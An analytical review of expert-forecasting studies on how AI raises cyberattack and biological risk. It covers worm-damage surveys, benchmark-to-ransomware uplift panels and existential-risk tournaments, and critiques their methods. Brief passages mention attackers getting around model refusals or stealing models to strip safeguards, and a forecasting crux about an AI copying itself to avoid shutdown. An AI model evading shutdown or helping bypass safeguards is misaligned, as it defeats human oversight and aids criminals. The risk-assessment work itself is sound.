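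If every outcome above $100 billion in the table counted as $150 billion, the total would fall from $12 billion to about $4.3 billion. So the respondents' high baselines may reflect a real disagreement with the authors about the worst case, or they may come from how the question was set up. Asking each respondent to describe how a worm could cause $1 trillion in damage would have helped distinguish these explanations.

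### Are ratios safer than levels?

Under Elite Exploit Uplift, expected damage rose from $15 billion to $67 billion for the median expert and from $10 billion to $33 billion for the median superforecaster. Halstead and Righetti reject the baselines, but they put the increase at two- to fivefold and report it as evidence that elite exploits are a key bottleneck.

Relying on the ratio of the two totals is reasonable if the same factor inflates both. Someone who overestimates the cost of every worm tenfold will still get the ratio right. An error that adds the same amount to both totals does not cancel out. Suppose the true figures are $2 billion and $20 billion, and the choice of bins adds $10 billion to each. The answers will be $12 billion and $30 billion, and the ratio will fall from 10 to 2.5. The ratio also depends heavily on the highest bins, so whether AI raises the chance of a trillion-dollar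 year from 0.1% to 0.2% or to 0.5% can matter more than everything respondents believe about ordinary worms.

The estimated increase in the chance of a $10 billion worm is probably more reliable, because it does not depend on how respondents spread their probabilities over the largest losses. Both groups estimated a threefold increase or a little more, but with so few respondents, their agreement could be luck.

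An AI company or a government can't decide how much to spend on prevention from a ratio alone, even a correct one. Applied to the historical rate of $1 billion a year, the superforecasters' ratio implies about $2.3 billion of extra damage and the experts' ratio about $3.5 billion, both within the rough range of $1–10 billion a year that Halstead and Righetti's risk model gives for the extra damage. The totals the two groups gave themselves imply $23 billion and $52 billion. A safeguard that cost $10 billion a year and removed all of the extra risk would be worth buying according to the totals, but not according to the ratios.

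### Release policies and safeguards

The researchers also asked how much two release policies would change the chance of a $10 billion worm under Elite Exploit Uplift, compared with releasing open-weight models without safeguards. They could not have answered this with the risk model, which assumes that defenders gain nothing from AI. The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought that either policy would reduce the risk, but respondents disagreed widely about how much, and some expected only a small effect.

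Respondents thought that keeping models on company servers and training them to refuse would mostly stop hobbyists and individual professionals. More sophisticated attackers could get around the refusals, or steal the model, remove its safeguards and sell elite exploits to others. Companies could watch for suspicious use, but would struggle to tell criminals from legitimate security researchers.

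Respondents often doubted that a four-month head start for defenders was long enough, since defenders may have many flaws to fix. Halstead and Righetti think it plausible that users of common software install 90% of patches within two weeks to three months of release. If installation takes three months, defenders would have to find the flaws and write the patches in the first month. Some respondents also argued that the open release after the head start would cancel out the benefit. Anthropic has since tried the first half of this policy. It initially gave Claude Mythos only to about 150 vetted organisations, but did not follow this with an open-weight release.

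## Two SaferAI panels that turned AI test scores into attack estimates

The worm survey tied its estimates to the result of an imaginary study. SaferAI instead ties its estimates to scores on benchmarks that AI developers already run, so anyone who knows a new model's score can look up how much a panel of experts thought a model with that score would help attackers. It has tried this with two panels. The first estimated a single probability in a two-hour online workshop. The second spent much longer estimating ten parameters of a ransomware attack.

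### A ladder of hacking exercises

For the first panel, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) used Cybench, a benchmark of 40 exercises from hacking competitions. In each exercise, the player analyses or breaks into a small program to find a hidden piece of text. Cybench lists the fastest human team's time for each exercise, from a few minutes to about a day. AI models that fail the exercises that took humans minutes rarely solve those that took hours, so the hardest exercise a model can solve is a rough measure of its ability.

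The experts considered a criminal group that sends targeted phishing emails to staff at an S&P 500 company. If the emails work, the group installs malware, spreads through the network, and steals data or money or demands a ransom. The panel estimated only the chance that the group succeeds in creating and deploying the malware, assuming that the emails had worked and that the group had full access to an AI model. Professional forecasters in another study had estimated this chance at 25% without AI. For each of five exercises, the experts estimated the chance if that exercise were the hardest the AI could solve.

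SaferAI invited 20 people who knew both AI and security, and 11 accepted. Two of them could not attend in the end, and two more left after the first hour. Seven answered every question, but the researchers excluded two people for misreading it. The published answers therefore come from seven people for the two easiest exercises and from only five for the other three. The experts worked in two separate groups, A and B, whose final answers average as follows:

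| Exercise | Fastest human team | Answers | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 7 | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 7 | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| Unbreakable | 123 minutes | 5 | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 minutes | 5 | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| Frog WAF | 330 minutes | 5 | 72% | 38% | 58% |

Murray and colleagues conclude that AI models of the time raised the chance of success from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve all of Cybench would raise it to 40–65%. The panel did not estimate the 30–35% range directly. In government tests, the models of the time reliably solved most exercises that took humans up to 32 minutes and very few harder ones, so Murray and colleagues interpolated between the panel's estimates for the 7-minute and 42-minute exercises.

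The range of 40–65% hides the panel's disagreement. For the hardest exercise, Group A's average is above that range and Group B's is below it. None of the five people gave an answer between 38% and 70%, so the overall mean of 58% doesn't match anyone's estimate.

### What the two groups said to each other

Group A thought that an AI model that solves hard technical problems would help criminal groups a lot, because many of them have limited technical skills. Group B thought that competition exercises are isolated puzzles, while real malware has to handle many connected problems at once. It also thought that few criminals know how to get good results from an AI model. Both arguments are reasonable, and a higher Cybench score would not show which is right, because the groups disagreed about what the score means.

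The researchers split the experts into two groups, separating colleagues from the same organisation and including people from government and the private sector in both. The workshop followed the IDEA protocol. For each exercise, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read a description and answer, five minutes to discuss, and two and a half minutes to revise their answers.

Most answers hardly changed after the discussion. Of the 29 published answers, 10 stayed the same, and the median change was one percentage point. The largest change was on the easiest exercise, where one expert, who had probably misunderstood the question at first, went from 75% to 30%.

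The discussions also brought the estimates within each group closer together. For Just Another Pickle Jail, Group A's first answers ranged from 40% to 60% and its final answers from 55% to 60%. Group B's two members started at 32% and 35% and both ended at 33%. But the gap between the groups' averages grew from 18 to 25 percentage points. One member of Group B, who had remarked that they could not have solved Just Another Pickle Jail in four hours, wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to think less about how hard an exercise was and more about whether it resembled a real network.

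This suggests that five answers shaped by two conversations contain less information than five independent ones. But the split could also be due to chance in who was in which group. If the five final answers for the hardest exercise were divided at random into a group of three and a group of two, the three highest would all be in the group of three one time in ten. A final round in which each group read the other's arguments would have helped to distinguish between the two explanations.

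### The baseline, the exclusions and the curve

The experts saw the 25% baseline before they answered, and it clearly influenced them. Nobody answered below 25%, and several answers were barely above it, including one of 25.1%. No one knows enough about criminal groups to tell 25.1% from 25%, so these experts probably started from the baseline and added a little for the AI.

If so, the estimated effect of AI depends on a baseline that the panel did not choose. For the hardest exercise, the average answer was 33 percentage points above the 25% baseline, which makes success 2.3 times as likely. The same increase would have made success more than four times as likely if the forecasters had supplied a baseline of 10%, but only 1.7 times as likely if they had supplied 50%. The experts also received the 25% without a range, although the forecasters must have been somewhat unsure of it.

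Participants reported another kind of anchoring. Because they saw the exercises in order of increasing difficulty, they felt some pressure to raise their estimate each time. But two of the five who finished lowered their estimate between Network Tools and Unbreakable, even though the fastest human team had taken three times as long to solve Unbreakable. One of them explained that Unbreakable seemed more tedious than creative, so solving it showed less about how much an AI could help an attacker. Giving the exercises to different experts in different orders would have shown how much the order mattered.

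The exclusions are harder to judge. Murray and colleagues removed two people's answers after conversations following the workshop confirmed that both had misread the question. This was better than averaging in answers to a different question. But researchers tend to look for misreadings where answers seem odd, so they will miss someone who misreads the question and gives a plausible number. The published table appears to omit the two people's answers, so readers cannot check how much difference they made. For the hardest exercise, two more answers of 38% would have lowered the mean to 52%, and two of 75% would have raised it to 63%.

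Some of the remaining experts also made different assumptions. They asked how good the company's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the AI could solve the exercise every time or only once. Two hours was not enough to settle all these questions.

The researchers then fitted a curve through the five points, relating the chance of success to human solve time, with a Bayesian method that gives less weight to points on which the experts disagree. This is sensible if disagreement is random error around one true value. Here, the curve most closely follows the easy exercises, where everyone agreed that AI would make little difference, and is least certain about the hard ones, which matter most for future models. At the hard end, it also runs through the gap between the two groups.

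Murray and colleagues warn against reading precise values off the curve but suggest using it for rough estimates for future models. Two curves, one for each view of what the exercises show, would be better for that purpose. Readers could then choose between them, or weight them, as evidence comes in about how criminals use AI.

### Nine experts on a ransomware attack

The second panel covered a whole attack. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) approached 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom agreed to take part. In their scenario, a group of about ten people with about $1 million, which corresponds to TA3 in the worm survey, uses ransomware supplied by a larger criminal organisation. The group breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in a public web application, copies its files, locks the originals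 and demands around $100,000.

The experts estimated ten parameters. Four were quantities without an upper limit: the number of such groups, each group's attempts per year, the ransom, and the victim's recovery costs. The other six were probabilities, for which the researchers had set these baselines:

| Step | Chance of success without AI |
|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 60% |
| Running malicious code | 50% |
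| Gaining administrator rights | 70% |
| Moving to other machines | 65% |
| Locking the files | 80% |
| Getting the victim to pay | 30% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 3% chance that the whole attack succeeds. If AI made each step one-fifth more likely to succeed, that chance would triple to nearly 10%. An expert who thinks AI helps only a little at every step may be predicting a large increase in successful attacks without realizing it.

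The researchers did not ask about steps with a baseline of 85% or more, but each expert still had to give 50 four-point estimates, one for every parameter at each of five levels of AI ability. The experts answered in their own time, met online for a discussion led by superforecasters, and then gave a second set of estimates.

This design fixed some of the pilot's problems. The experts had far more time and gave ranges as well as best guesses. The question was also clearer, because Murray and colleagues define the hardest exercise an AI can solve as one it solves more than nine times out of ten, while mostly failing at anything harder.

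The researchers also added a second benchmark, BountyBench, for some parameters. It consists of real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. After the pilot, the researchers had written that more competition exercises would not help, because the uncertainty was about what such exercises show about real attacks. BountyBench has no human solve times, so they had an AI model rank the flaws by difficulty in several ways, combined the rankings, and asked an expert to check part of the result.

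Each parameter depended on only one of the two benchmarks, whichever seemed more relevant, and the match was sometimes poor. Neither benchmark tests whether an AI can frighten a company into paying a ransom, and many of the experts found it hard to infer negotiating skill from hacking exercises. Some argued that AI models that are good at programming also tend to be good at negotiating. Others replied that this was becoming less true because developers now train models more specifically on technical tasks. The chance of payment was among the probabilities the panel disagreed on most.

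### How the simulation mixes the experts

Nine experts with 50 estimates each produce 450 ranges. To combine these into one distribution of yearly damage, the researchers first turn each range into a curve. Suppose an expert is 80% sure that a probability lies between 40% and 75%, with a best guess of 60%. The researchers use a computer to search for a curve that peaks near 60% and has 80% of its area between 40% and 75%. For probabilities, they use the beta distribution, a flexible family of curves that only cover values from 0% to 100%.

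For quantities, they use a related curve called the PERT distribution, which has a minimum *a*, a most likely value *m* and a maximum *b*. Its mean is

(*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6

The expert's best guess becomes *m*, and the computer adjusts *a* and *b* until the curve fits the expert's range. If an expert's best guess is 10 attacks per group per year, and the fitted minimum and maximum are 5 and 45, the mean is (5 + 4 × 10 + 45) / 6 = 15, which is 50% above the best guess. If the maximum were 105, the mean would be 25. An expert who is unsure how bad things could get therefore raises the estimated damage, even if their best guess is the same as everyone else's.

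Each round of the Monte Carlo simulation picks one of the nine experts at random and draws every parameter from that expert's curves, so each expert accounts for about a ninth of the results. The combined result is a mixture distribution.

The computer uses one expert's estimates at a time because an expert who thinks AI helps with one parameter often thinks it helps with others too. Suppose one expert believes that AI doubles the number of attackers, their attempts and their success rate, while another believes that it changes none of these. The first expects damage to rise eightfold and the second expects no change, so the average is 4.5 times the baseline. If the computer instead chose an expert at random for each parameter, it would sometimes combine the first expert's number of attackers with the second's success rate, and the average would be only about 3.4 times the baseline (1.5 ×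 1.5 × 1.5).

A mixture also preserves disagreement. If one expert gives a range of 10–20% and another gives 60–70%, a mixture keeps both ranges. Averaging the low and high values, as the IDEA guide suggests, gives 35–45%, which neither expert believes. With the pilot's data, a mixture would have shown the two groups as separate peaks.

One expert's extreme answers can still shift the mean of a mixture a lot, and that may have happened here. In the human panel's simulation, more than three-quarters of the results for the increase in damage were below the mean. Either one or two experts gave very high answers, or most gave distributions with long upper tails. A table of the totals implied by each expert's answers would show which.

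The simulation still understates each expert's uncertainty because it draws the ten parameters separately. An expert may be unsure whether AI is useful to criminals at all, and all ten values should be higher than the expert's best guesses if it is, or lower if it isn't. With separate draws, high and low values partly cancel out, so the expert's total looks more certain than it should.

The resulting distribution also describes uncertainty about the *average* yearly damage, so it does not show how much worse than average a bad year could be. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling the most extreme attacks separately, because people find it hard to allow for them when estimating an average.

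### Why quantities divided the panel

The experts disagreed far more about the four quantities than about the six probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%. If attackers already get into the network 60% of the time, AI can raise that by at most two-thirds. The number of attackers has no such limit, so one expert can expect it to rise by a tenth and another tenfold. Murray and colleagues accept that this limit may explain the whole difference.

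The experts' reasons suggest another factor. The quantities depend on how criminals and their victims behave, which is harder to infer from a hacking benchmark than technical success is. Some experts argued that the main obstacle for a new ransomware group is getting established criminals to accept it. LockBit, once the most active ransomware organisation, required a deposit of one bitcoin from new partners. Others thought that newcomers could work alone using old ransomware code, especially in countries with weak law enforcement. Those who disagreed replied that victims pay only if they believe the threat, and that a group needs a reputation to be believed.

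The experts also disagreed about the number of attempts. AI could take over the slowest technical work, such as finding flaws and writing exploits, and leave time for many more attacks. But a group that attacks more often also attracts more police attention, and may decide that the extra attacks are not worth the risk. Several arguments supported little change in ransoms, because criminals already base their demands on what a company can afford. But some experts feared nastier attacks, for example on healthcare providers, with threats to harm patients.

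Disagreement about the quantities also grew as the exercises became harder, which is what one would expect if experts disagree about a rate of growth. If one expert thinks each step up in AI ability brings 10% more attackers and another thinks 50% more, their estimates differ by about a third after one step and almost fivefold after five. Uncertainty about AI abilities that did not yet exist probably also widened the disagreement.

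In the later panel, the spread of the probability estimates stayed about the same from the easiest exercise to the hardest. In the pilot, it widened, with final answers ranging from 25.5% to 30% for the easiest exercise and from 38% to 75% for the hardest. The pilot's baseline of 25% left much more room for increases than most of the later baselines, which were between 50% and 80%. The later panel's spread may have stayed steady only because the high estimates could not rise much further, so it does not show that the experts were as sure about future AI as about existing models.

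Estimates also rose faster with difficulty on BountyBench than on Cybench. One possible reason is that BountyBench uses real software flaws, which are better evidence of what an AI can do for an attacker. Another is that the five flaws chosen from BountyBench covered a wider range of difficulty than the five Cybench exercises.

### Checks on the experts and on the baselines

Murray and colleagues could not check the experts' answers against the truth, so they checked whether each expert's confidence made sense given the others' answers. An expert whose best guess is far from the group's mean has reason to be less sure and should give a wider range. For each expert, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between the width of the ranges and the distance of the best guesses from the mean. A correlation of 1 means the expert's ranges always get wider as the guesses get further from the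 mean, and 0 means there is no connection. The nine experts' correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38.

A low value is a weak reason to distrust an expert, because the test assumes that all the experts have the same information. An expert who has seen the inside of a ransomware group might be right to disagree confidently with everyone else, but would still score badly. The group's mean may also be wrong, and then an overconfident expert who gives narrow ranges around it would score well.

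Two individual answers look more like lapses. One expert gave AI-assisted attackers a value only a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same estimate for one parameter at all five levels of AI ability. That may have been deliberate, since someone who believes company policy decides whether victims pay has no reason to change the estimate when the AI gets better at hacking. But with 200 numbers to fill in per round, some carelessness is likely, and each expert has a weight of one-ninth.

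The baselines received less scrutiny than the uplift estimates. The researchers based them on incident reports and industry statistics, which were often weak, and had one expert review each risk model. To test this kind of review, Murray and colleagues gave a reviewer twelve probabilities, including three they had falsified along with the supporting reasons. The reviewer objected to all three.

They regard this as a success, but they had warned the reviewer that some values might be false, and the reviewer clearly disagreed with only one of the three changes. That was the value for collecting the victim's files, which they had lowered from 90% to 25%. They had raised the value for gaining administrator rights from 70% to 90%, which the reviewer found a little high. They had also raised the value for running malicious code from 50% to 85%. The reviewer called this "probably a little high"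 and suggested 60%, which corrected 25 of the 35 points but may still have been influenced by the false value. Smaller errors could easily get through an ordinary review, where the reviewer gets no warning.

The model also leaves out any new defences that companies adopt in response to AI, on the grounds that attackers will probably adopt AI faster. It treats each step as either a success or a failure, although a clumsy break-in can succeed and still make later steps harder. It assumes that criminals can get around an AI model's safeguards. The researchers used a human panel for only one of the nine attack scenarios and simulated experts for the other eight. They advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

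### When AI outgrows the benchmark

Using either panel's estimates requires deciding which exercise is the hardest that a given AI model can solve. This is simple only if models solve every exercise up to some level of difficulty and none beyond it. The best BountyBench result available to the researchers came from an OpenAI system that found five flaws. These were numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in the researchers' difficulty ranking of 47 flaws, so the system missed most of the easy ones and found some of the hardest.

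To place the system on the scale, Murray and colleagues added up the five ranks, which gives 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would take the sum past 113, so they treated the system as one that finds the 14 easiest flaws and no others. The human panel had made no estimate for number 14, so the researchers moved down to the next flaw the panel had considered. They give that flaw's rank as 13 in one place and 16 in another. If 16 is correct, their rule would have taken them down to number 3.

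Rounding down had a similar effect on Cybench. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model at the time, solved 55% of the 37 exercises that Anthropic ran. Three ways of converting this score put the model's limit at exercises that took humans between about 20 and 45 minutes. The estimate for "current" AI in late 2025 was instead based on the nearest easier exercise on the human panel's list, which had taken 11 minutes, so it described a model weaker than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

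Scores have also risen quickly. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% in early 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved more than half months later. More than a year of progress has followed, including Claude Mythos, so the strongest models can probably now solve all or nearly all of Cybench.

The mapping stops working as intended once a model solves every exercise. The experts estimated how much an AI would help criminals if the hardest exercise on their list were the limit of its ability. A model that solves the whole benchmark with ease may be far more useful to them, but it gets the same estimate, and so does every better model after it. A high score can also mean that the developer trained the model on the exercises, in which case the estimate would be too high.

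Murray and colleagues foresaw this, and their method allows only benchmarks on which the best models still score well below the maximum. A benchmark therefore has to be replaced when models catch up with it, and each replacement needs a new panel because the experts' answers refer to particular exercises. The pilot's Cybench estimates were probably out of date in less than two years. Recruiting nine people for the second panel took 43 invitations, and each of the nine had to make 50 estimates twice.

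As AI catches up, the panels' answers about a future model become predictions about the present, which researchers can compare with events. According to Murray and colleagues, one of their ransomware models predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, each group will carry out substantially more attacks, enough for companies that track cybercrime to notice. If that doesn't happen, the estimates would need revising. A rise would be harder to interpret, because ransomware groups also change their methods for other reasons, and criminals may be using a better AI model by the time anyone has counted the attacks.

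## How the two groups differ in larger studies of AI risk

In the worm survey, the median expert's probability of a $10 billion worm under Elite Exploit Uplift was almost three times the median superforecaster's, but at most eight experts answered. Experts were also much more worried than superforecasters in some larger studies of other AI risks, but the gap is small or absent in the more recent studies.

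### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. The Forecasting Research Institute had 169 superforecasters and experts estimate the risks from AI, nuclear weapons and disease. They worked alone at first and then in teams, and could win money for giving persuasive reasons. Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 yet, so for distant questions the organisers rewarded participants for correctly predicting each other's answers.

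Asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, 88 superforecasters gave a median of 2.13% and 30 AI experts gave a median of 12%. For human extinction caused by AI, the medians were 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts.

The experts were also more worried about other dangers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 9%. In percentage points, the groups differed most on AI and least on nuclear war. But the experts' median for extinction was about 7 times the superforecasters' for nuclear war (0.55% versus 0.074%) and about 8 times for AI.

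People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for disease and nuclear weapons. Knowing a lot about AI is little help in judging the risk of nuclear war, so some of the gap between the two groups probably comes from their general views on how fragile the world is.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the participants argued for four months and neither side moved the other much. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the case for worrying about AI, so the institute ran a follow-up to check.

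### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI for the follow-up, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew AI well. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

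| Group | Median before | Median after | Range before | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0000001–3% | 0.0001–2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 4–65% | 2.4–55% |

The researchers chose these people because they disagreed, so the gap between 0.12% and 20% doesn't measure how far experts and superforecasters differ in general. The ranges are more informative. By the end, the most worried sceptic and the least worried member of the concerned group almost agreed, while the sceptics' answers differed from one another by up to a factor of 20,000.

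Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and none raised theirs. Three of the six attributed the change to governments and the public beginning to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one gave a reason closer to an argument, which was a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error.

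Participants changed their views little despite considerable effort. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. They read background material, debated on a forum and held one-to-one video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. Rosenberg and colleagues judged that the groups summarised each other's arguments well. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary found that the sceptics' account of the concerned position left out that group's first point, that humanity survives only if many things go right, some of them unlikely.

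Participants also looked for "cruxes", events before 2030 that would change their forecasts for 2100. They and the researchers suggested about 250. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

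The arithmetic of such questions makes the result less surprising. A person's current estimate is the average of what they would believe if the event happened and if it did not, weighted by the chance of each. If both sides assign the event the same probability, neither can expect the gap to shrink, because each expects its own estimate to stay the same on average.

The gap can shrink on average if the two sides disagree about how likely the event is. Suppose a worried participant puts the risk at 25% and gives the event a 50% chance, and would move to 35% if it happened and 15% if it did not. A sceptic puts the risk at 0.1% and gives the event a 10% chance, and would move to 0.55% if it happened and 0.05% if it did not. The gap would be about 34 points if the event happened and 15 if it did not. An outsider who gives the event a 30% chance would expect a gap of about 21 points, down from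 25. The real question had a much smaller effect, which means that the two groups mostly expected the same things by 2030 or would not have changed their minds much either way.

The two groups also made similar forecasts about AI's abilities by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would by then exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant areas, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450.

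The groups' median estimates of the probability of a severe outcome from AI within the next thousand years were 40% and 30%. Besides covering a longer period than the question about 2100, this question counted less extreme outcomes, such as a halving of the population or very low well-being. The longer period probably did more to narrow the gap, because the medians were still 32% and 1% when the researchers kept the deadline of 2100 and asked only about the death of 60% of humanity.

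### Biological risk

The 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* is the closest in design to the worm survey. Its 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the risk that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000. They then estimated the same risk assuming that AI had passed a stated test.

The median expert put this at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the forecasters' results as similar but gives no separate medians for them in its summary. The fivefold increase is somewhat larger than the three- to fourfold increase in the worm survey, but the large difference between the groups did not recur.

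Similar medians can hide wide disagreement between individuals. Parry, Williams and colleagues later asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about a nearly identical risk (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. By comparison, the two groups' medians for AI extinction in the 2022 tournament differed by a factor of about 8.

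Parry and colleagues then told respondents about a trial in which AI models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to how beginners did on laboratory tasks. Of the 65 people who answered a second time, 26 lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. The estimates also moved much closer together. Respondents had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial result, so it is unclear how much of this came from the evidence rather than conformity.

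In a smaller exercise, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) used a risk model, as the worm survey did, to estimate the yearly chance that a lone attacker or very small group would start an epidemic. The model's six parameters included the number of people with the right training and the share of them who would try. The estimate was 0.15% without further AI help and 1.0% if AI could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning.

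Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the analysis and gave their own estimates. Their medians were 0.1% (90% range 0.01–1%) and 0.6% (0.1–3.3%), a sixfold increase that is close to the one in the larger study. But they had probably seen Righetti's figures before giving their own.

The larger study also asked about safeguards. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the epidemic risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies prevented users from bypassing their models' refusals and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the two measures together would remove about nine-tenths of the risk added by AI.

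Respondents to the worm survey were less confident in safeguards. One likely reason is that someone making a biological virus usually has to order physical material from a company, which can refuse, while a hacker needs no such supplier.

OpenAI's o3 model soon met one of the study's conditions. By April 2025, it could match the top virologists on the test, which most participants had not expected until after 2030. The experts' answers then imply a 1.5% risk for 2028. But people who thought this ability was at least five years away probably imagined an AI that was also better than o3 at many other things. If so, 1.5% is too high for a model like o3, as the laboratory trial also suggests.

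### The 2026 panel

The largest group of experts belongs to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, along with about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Not all of them answer every survey. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports responses from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were 97 think-tank researchers, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry, so most of them probably know more about AI than about cybercrime.

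The ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, included a question on cybercrime. Respondents predicted the losses that victims would report to the FBI if AI progress up to 2030 was slow, leaving AI a capable assistant, or rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these medians for the experts:

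| Year | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

Rapid progress adds about 52% to losses in 2031. The experts also gave a one-in-four chance that losses under rapid progress would reach at least $93 billion that year.

These forecasts are low compared with the recent trend. Reported losses rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, or about 27% a year. At that rate they would reach about $87 billion in 2031. The experts' medians imply growth of about 14% a year with slow AI progress and 22% with rapid progress, in which AI outdoes the best humans. Fast growth often slows, but the experts may also have started from the latest figure and added too little.

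The answers for 2026 are also odd, because the two medians are $6 billion apart even though the year was almost half over and the scenarios describe the world in 2030. Respondents may have taken "rapid" to mean that AI was already advancing faster than they thought. They may also have felt they should give a different number for each scenario.

The 52% is not comparable with the threefold increase in the worm survey, because the slow scenario still allows AI to improve and the worm survey's baseline does not. The FBI figures also include only losses that victims report, and many respondents expected future losses to come mainly from deception, such as deepfakes and personalised scam messages. The figures may therefore leave out a company that loses a week's production to a worm.

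The institute's highlights give only the experts' answers on cybercrime, but they give all three groups' estimates of the chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. On this question, the superforecasters were slightly more worried than the experts, with a median of 70% compared with 62%. The public's median was 35%. Both the experts and the superforecasters thought that if such an event happened, there was an even chance of it happening by 2035. The causes they named most often were errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and cyberattacks.

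The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% with slow AI progress and 10% with rapid progress. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave 12% without assuming a rate of progress. The later panel appears less worried, even though AI improved a great deal in between. It draws on a wider range of professions, which may explain the difference.

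### Why experts might be more worried

Two findings count against the idea that the groups differ because experts know more. If that were the reason, superforecasters should have moved towards the experts as they learned, and in the eight-week project they didn't. Experts should also have done better on questions that have since been answered, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equal overall.

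Knowledge of actual events may still affect how worried forecasters are. Rosenberg and colleagues report that theoretical arguments rarely persuaded the sceptics, who said they would change their minds if AI systems showed dangerous abilities in practice. AI systems have shown many new abilities since 2023. By 2026, the panel's superforecasters were as worried about a harmful event as the experts, while the public, who presumably follow AI less closely, were much less worried. But these were different people answering a different question, so the comparison is only suggestive.

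Selection could produce a gap between the two groups even if expertise had no effect. People who think AI might kill everyone have more reason to study it and to spend months in a tournament about it. Readers discussing the 2022 results noted that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. AI catastrophe is a major concern in that movement. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and the experts who stayed may have been the most worried.

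Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, and 900 put the risk at 1% while 100 put it at 20%. If a tenth of the first group and half of the second sign up for a study, the mean rises from 2.9% to 7.8%, but the median stays at 1%. Selection would raise the median by a similar amount only if about half the participants came from the more worried group. That would be 15 of the tournament's 30 AI experts, and organisers who recruit through one movement's contacts could easily find that many.

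The later studies fit this explanation. The biological-risk study recruited experts from leading molecular biology laboratories as well as from biosecurity workshops and think tanks, the 2026 panel includes many economists, and the groups mostly agreed in both. However, some people enter a field because good evidence has convinced them that it matters, so selection is not always a source of error, and leaving these people out would bias the sample in the other direction.

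Published figures may also have anchored the answers. The tournament's background material on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%, and the experts' median for extinction was 3%. The superforecasters read the same list, but their median was 0.38%. Anchoring could therefore explain the gap only if it affected the experts more, which is possible because superforecasters have more practice with probabilities.

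The way a question asks for a probability can matter even more. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5% when people answered in percentages, and about 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds and were shown different examples. A staff member of the Forecasting Research Institute expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, because the experts already had opinions and the superforecasters were used to probabilities. Nobody had tested this on either group, but it would be easy to assign experts at random to answer in percentages or odds.

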